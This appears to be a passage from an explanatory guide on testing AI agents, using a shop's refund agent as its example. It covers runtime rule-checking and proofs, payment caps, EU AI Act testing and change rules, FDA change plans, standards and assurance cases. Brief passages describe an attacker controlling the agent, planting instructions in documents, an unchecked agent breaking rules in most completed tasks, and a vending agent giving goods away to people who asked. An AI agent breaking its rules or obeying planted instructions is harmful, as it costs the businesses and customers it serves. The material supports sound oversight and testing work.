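Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks, and the airline tasks needed 24 rules. An airline task cost $0.80 on average with checks and $0.32 without them, because the agent made a new plan at every turn of the conversation. The proofs also assume that tools behave as described. The monitor stops the run when a result contradicts a tool's description, but the money may already have been sent by then.

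Comparisons between such systems are still limited. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that developers usually propose each system with its own benchmark, and that most of the tests concern deliberate attacks.

### What limits cost in usefulness

Some researchers would put most of the effort into the code around the model. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) argues for checking every action in separate code before it runs, so that safety doesn't depend on the model being correct or well-intentioned. A large practical advantage over statistical tests is that the proof of the refund limit remains valid as long as nobody changes the payment code, while the 3,000 clean runs must be repeated whenever the shop changes the model or the prompt.

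How these checks affect the number of tasks an agent completes depends on the work. Agents completed more of the airline and retail tasks with Soteria, probably because those jobs follow standard procedures. But on Toolathlon, a set of long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the selected tasks without checks and 18.6% with Soteria. However, the unchecked agent broke at least one rule in more than half of the tasks it completed. One rule required it to read back every file it wrote. Enforcing that rule may not justify completing fewer tasks, but enforcing a rule against refunding strangers would.

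Many mistakes are also possible within the limits, such as paying £30.60 to a customer whose 60 days have run out. The shop can put the 60-day rule into code as well, and then the rule about clearance goods. But each added rule makes the agent more like the script it replaced, including the script's trouble with combinations that nobody foresaw. The model still has to make the judgments that code handles badly, such as whether "it drips a little" describes a fault, and checks at the payment tool can't verify those judgments.

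A daily cap has a similar weakness. A shop with 50,000 refunds a year, averaging £30, pays out about £4,100 a day. The cap has to be higher than that, or it will block honest customers after Christmas. An attacker who controls the agent could therefore still take several thousand pounds before the cap blocks further refunds.

For the refund desk, strict limits on money and identity are clearly worth having, since a correct refund almost never breaks them. There are exceptions, such as a customer who spent £4.50 posting back the leaking kettle and may be owed £35.10, which is more than the purchase price. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes allowing low-risk actions, blocking unacceptable ones and sending uncertain ones to a person. Under that scheme, the agent would pay £30.60 itself and pass the postage claim to a clerk. If 3% of refunds needed a clerk, the clerks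 would see about four a day. If they approved nearly every postage claim, the shop could raise the limit to cover postage, then rerun the second test with the new figure.

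## What laws and standards ask of test evidence

The law requires testing for some uses of AI. The broadest such law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to test them before release and monitor them afterwards. The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent needs this testing depends mainly on what people use it for. A shop, for example, can usually decide for itself how much to test its refund agent.

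### Three refund desks under the AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, an explanatory note, excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons".

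The Act therefore does not cover the 30-day rule. It does cover the fraud model, because the model infers a label from a claim, even though it has no steps to choose and its weights stay fixed. Fixed weights don't exclude it because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The Act also covers the refund agent, and would cover an otherwise scripted robot that uses a language model to read complaints.

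A large set of handwritten rules with an engine that reasons from them might qualify as AI, because the recital includes programs that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

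The Act's testing duties apply only to high-risk systems, so most AI systems have none. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common kinds of agent by what they do. A customer-service agent that issues refunds has to meet transparency and data protection rules, but it becomes high-risk only if it is part of credit or insurance decisions. A shop that uses such an agent for refunds must therefore make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, but the Act doesn't require it to measure how often the agent pays the wrong person.

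Suppose the shop starts selling kettles on instalments and the same agent decides who gets credit. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that denies people loans as a high-risk use, so the testing duties would apply even if the model and harness were unchanged. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk uses in May 2026. In *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect these guidelines to influence regulators, although they aren't strictly binding.

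### What the Act requires of tests

*Article 9*, as amended in July 2026 and published on the European Commission's website, requires testing before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. For the credit agent, the threshold might be wrong decisions on fewer than 1 in 100 applications, with 95% confidence. The developers would then need about 300 varied test applications without an error. They have to set the metric and threshold before testing, so they can't afterwards choose whichever measure makes the agent look best.

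The Act doesn't specify a failure rate or a confidence level. Article 9 also requires systems to "perform consistently" but doesn't specify how to measure consistency. If a system grants an applicant credit in some runs and not in others, average accuracy can hide the inconsistency, while pass^k would reveal it. A developer could probably justify either measure under the Act.

*Article 15* adds duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It doesn't prescribe particular tests, but the methods described earlier fit it well.

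| Duty | A suitable test for the credit agent |
|---|---|
| Declare accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use | Report the error rate with its confidence interval, and pass^k beside it |
| Withstand errors and faults in the system or its surroundings | Make the credit database time out or return an empty record |
| Limit harmful feedback loops if the system continues to learn | Run the same applications with and without notes saved from earlier ones |
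| Resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour | Plant instructions in an applicant's documents |

After release, providers of high-risk systems must collect evidence from real use and use it to update their risk assessment. They must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Refusing people credit because of their ethnicity could qualify, but overpaying for a purchase by a few pounds would not.

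A limited live trial of a high-risk system also needs more preparation. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) explains that the permitted route requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. The shop couldn't let the credit agent decide ten real applications a day without meeting these requirements.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before many were due to start. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which may happen soon for an agent whose model changes twice a year.

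The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause. The transparency rules for systems that interact with people kept their start date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance that the Commission was still due to publish in July, including on risk management and monitoring after release.

### When a change requires a new assessment

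Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including credit, the provider does this without an outside inspector.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The term means a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 exempts changes in systems that continue to "learn" if the provider determined and assessed those changes in advance.

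Schnurr gives examples of changes to hiring software that are hard to classify. A vendor might replace the language model with a newer version that is noticeably more or less accurate. An employer might use a setting the vendor provides to lower the cut-off for its shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code. How a change is classified depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define that assessment's scope broadly.

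When a changed product needs a new assessment, general EU guidance on product rules lets the manufacturer keep test results for aspects that the change doesn't affect. This helps less with agents, because one new sentence in the prompt can affect any decision.

Small changes can also add up, as when a few saved notes gave the refund desk an unofficial 50-day return period. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require periodic checks of whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial one, though this would add to providers' work. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

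The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to authorise predetermined change control plans for medical devices, and in 2024 the agency issued guidance for AI-enabled software. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will make and test it, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

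A similar plan for the refund agent might look like this:

```
Permitted change:  a newer version of the same company's model
Required tests:    3,000 new simulated complaints, no wrong refunds
                   all permission and payment-limit tests
If a test fails:   keep the old model
                   do not retest the same version
Not permitted:     new tools, higher limits, new kinds of decision
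```

The ban on retesting matters because a bad model can pass by luck. A model that issues a wrong refund in 1 of 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a mistake. If the shop tested that model twelve times on fresh complaints, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing twelve different models that were equally bad would carry the same risk.

FDA staff review a medical device's plan before authorising it, while the provider of a credit agent in the EU would normally assess its own. Even a reviewed plan can miss effects on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The unchanged alarm system may then perform worse, because its developers validated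 it on the old scores.

### Purposes, tools and responsibility

The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in documents such as the instructions and sales material. A credit agent's purpose is clear enough to test against. OpenClaw is much harder to assess because its users can ask it to do almost anything, and nobody can set a useful error threshold for an unspecified task.

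*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a fixed purpose its foundational flaw, because agents find paths that nobody programmed. That seems too strong for agents with narrow jobs. The refund agent's purpose is the same whether it searches the policy before or after looking up an order.

The objection is stronger when an agent takes on a new kind of task. Suppose a manager asks a general office agent to "sort out the vacancy for a shop assistant", and it ranks the applicants. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, but nobody deployed the agent for that purpose. Schnurr argues that the Act's rule on changes of purpose doesn't suit such cases, because it assumes that somebody changed the purpose deliberately.

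The company that uses an agent, which the Act calls the deployer, can also change it by adding tools. If the shop buys a refund agent and connects it to a credit database so it can approve instalment plans, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must test it. The original vendor must then supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. But according to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require the shop to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor may keep relying on tests of a version the shop no longer uses.

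Even without such changes, no single company may be able to test everything.

| Company | What it can test | What it usually can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model before release, including its dangerous abilities and resistance to attacks | The model with the shop's tools, policy and customers |
| Agent developer | The model with a particular prompt, harness and set of tools | Memory, settings and tools added after the sale |
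| Shop | The agent with its own orders and permissions, and a sample of real conversations | The model's training and internal workings |

The Act regulates the model and the agent separately. Companies that provide general-purpose models have their own duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate and reduce that risk. Tool use and autonomy can count towards that classification, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

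A model provider's tests before release can't replace the shop's tests of its agent. The provider never tested the model with `issue_refund`, so a model that did well in every evaluation of dangerous abilities could still refund Alice for Bob's kettle. The shop's tests can't replace the provider's either, because 3,000 correct refunds are no evidence about whether the model would help somebody build a weapon.

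For high-risk systems, the Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access they will give the provider. A shop with an ordinary refund agent has to negotiate these terms itself. It should at least ask which model version the developer tested, with which tools, and how much notice it will get before either changes.

### Whether agents need their own rules

The Commission says the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, although it calls its thinking "only preliminary". *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen took a similar position in April, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* adds that data protection, cybersecurity, consumer and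 product liability laws may also apply to agents.

Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers avoided regulating particular designs so that the Act wouldn't need a new definition whenever the technology changed. This approach is also practical because researchers still disagree about what an agent is, and a law that applied only to "agents" would give vendors a reason to call their products something else.

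Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act fits agents badly because it is written as if a system has clear boundaries at release, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a distinct role. They also consider accuracy, consistency and robustness poor measures of whether an agent does its job, though they think robustness is the best of the three.

Their main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found products that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. With newer models and a second agent as its manager, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

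The agent's better results at Anthropic didn't predict how it would handle a new set of customers. But a vending machine isn't a high-risk system, and Article 15 already requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise from dealing with people. The experiment is stronger evidence that developers need better ways to test robustness than that the law doesn't require such testing.

Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the Act for requiring a stop button as if stopping a system were simple. If somebody stops the refund agent after it pays but before it updates the order, the next run may pay again. A tester should therefore stop the agent at every step and check the records. The article recommends addressing agents in technical standards and official guidance, which would not require a new law.

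That approach is probably enough for agents with a narrow purpose, such as deciding on credit. The duties to set thresholds, test and monitor already exist, but developers lack an agreed method. General assistants are harder because the Act ties its testing duties to an intended purpose. Better test standards won't determine who is responsible when an assistant starts ranking job applicants on its own.

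### Binding law and voluntary guidance

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to support the EU AI Act. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that complies with a standard the EU has formally adopted is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Nannini and colleagues report that drafts cover risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. Most drafts had not reached public consultation in early 2026, and the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. The Future Society, a policy organisation, expected the standards to fall short on agents.

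International standards from ISO and IEC are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends ISO/IEC TS 4213 for an overview of how to measure classification models. Its planned replacement adds regression, clustering and recommendation. The current standard suits the fraud model well, but none of those four tasks describes an agent that looks up an order, talks with a customer and makes a payment. The newer ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) adapts established software testing standards to AI systems in general.

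Singapore released its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir knew of no other formal framework for agentic AI when they wrote their review. The framework says there is no consensus on what an agent is, but that agents usually plan and act over several steps towards a user's goal. It advises organisations to test whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and uses tools correctly, and to repeat tests because results vary.

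The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends testing before release and regularly in use, but it was not written with agents in mind. In January 2026 NIST asked for information on securing agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. That work could help with cases like Alice's request for Bob's refund, but it won't specify how many refunds a shop should test.

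| Document | Legal status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on the companies and systems it covers |
| European standards that support the Act | Voluntary, with a legal advantage once adopted |
| European Commission guidelines | Not binding; the Court of Justice has the final word |
| Change control plan authorised by the FDA | Sets the terms for changing that device without a new application |
| NIST, Singapore and ISO/IEC documents | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |

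### An assurance case for the refund agent

A company can satisfy a checklist without knowing whether its tests justify releasing the agent. An assurance case makes the justification explicit by stating a claim about the system, giving an argument for why the claim should hold, and linking that argument to evidence. Engineers have long used assurance cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 describes their structure, but the EU Act doesn't require them.

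Suppose the shop wants to claim that its agent, in one recorded configuration, can safely pay refunds of up to £40 without a clerk's approval. A short case might divide this claim into three smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed what the customer paid | Every payment goes through one function that enforces the limit, whatever the model requests | A proof of the function, the 1,110 scripted sequences, and a check that no other tool can pay |
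| The agent never pays a stranger | The harness takes the customer's identity from the login and compares it with the order | The test with Alice and Bob, which fails if a developer removes the ownership check |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds within these limits are wrong | The test complaints resemble real ones, and the agent behaves alike in tests and in use | 3,000 different simulated complaints without a wrong refund, and a reviewed sample of real conversations |

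Writing the arguments down makes them easier to challenge. A thief who has Bob's password can log in as Bob, so the claim about strangers is too strong, and the shop has to narrow it or add another check. The claim about wrong refunds depends on the accuracy of whoever judged the 3,000 runs. If a model judged them and catches only 90% of wrong refunds, finding none supports a rate below about 1 in 900, not 1 in 1,000.

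The case also shows which evidence a change affects. A new model would affect only the evidence for the claim about wrong refunds. If reviewers found 14 wrong refunds in 300 real conversations, that claim would be false no matter how well the agent had done in the tests.

An assurance case can look thorough and still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. A shop whose agent has handled thousands of refunds without a complaint could make the same mistake. Before collecting evidence, the shop should ask someone who didn't build the agent to write down what would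 prove each claim in its assurance case false.
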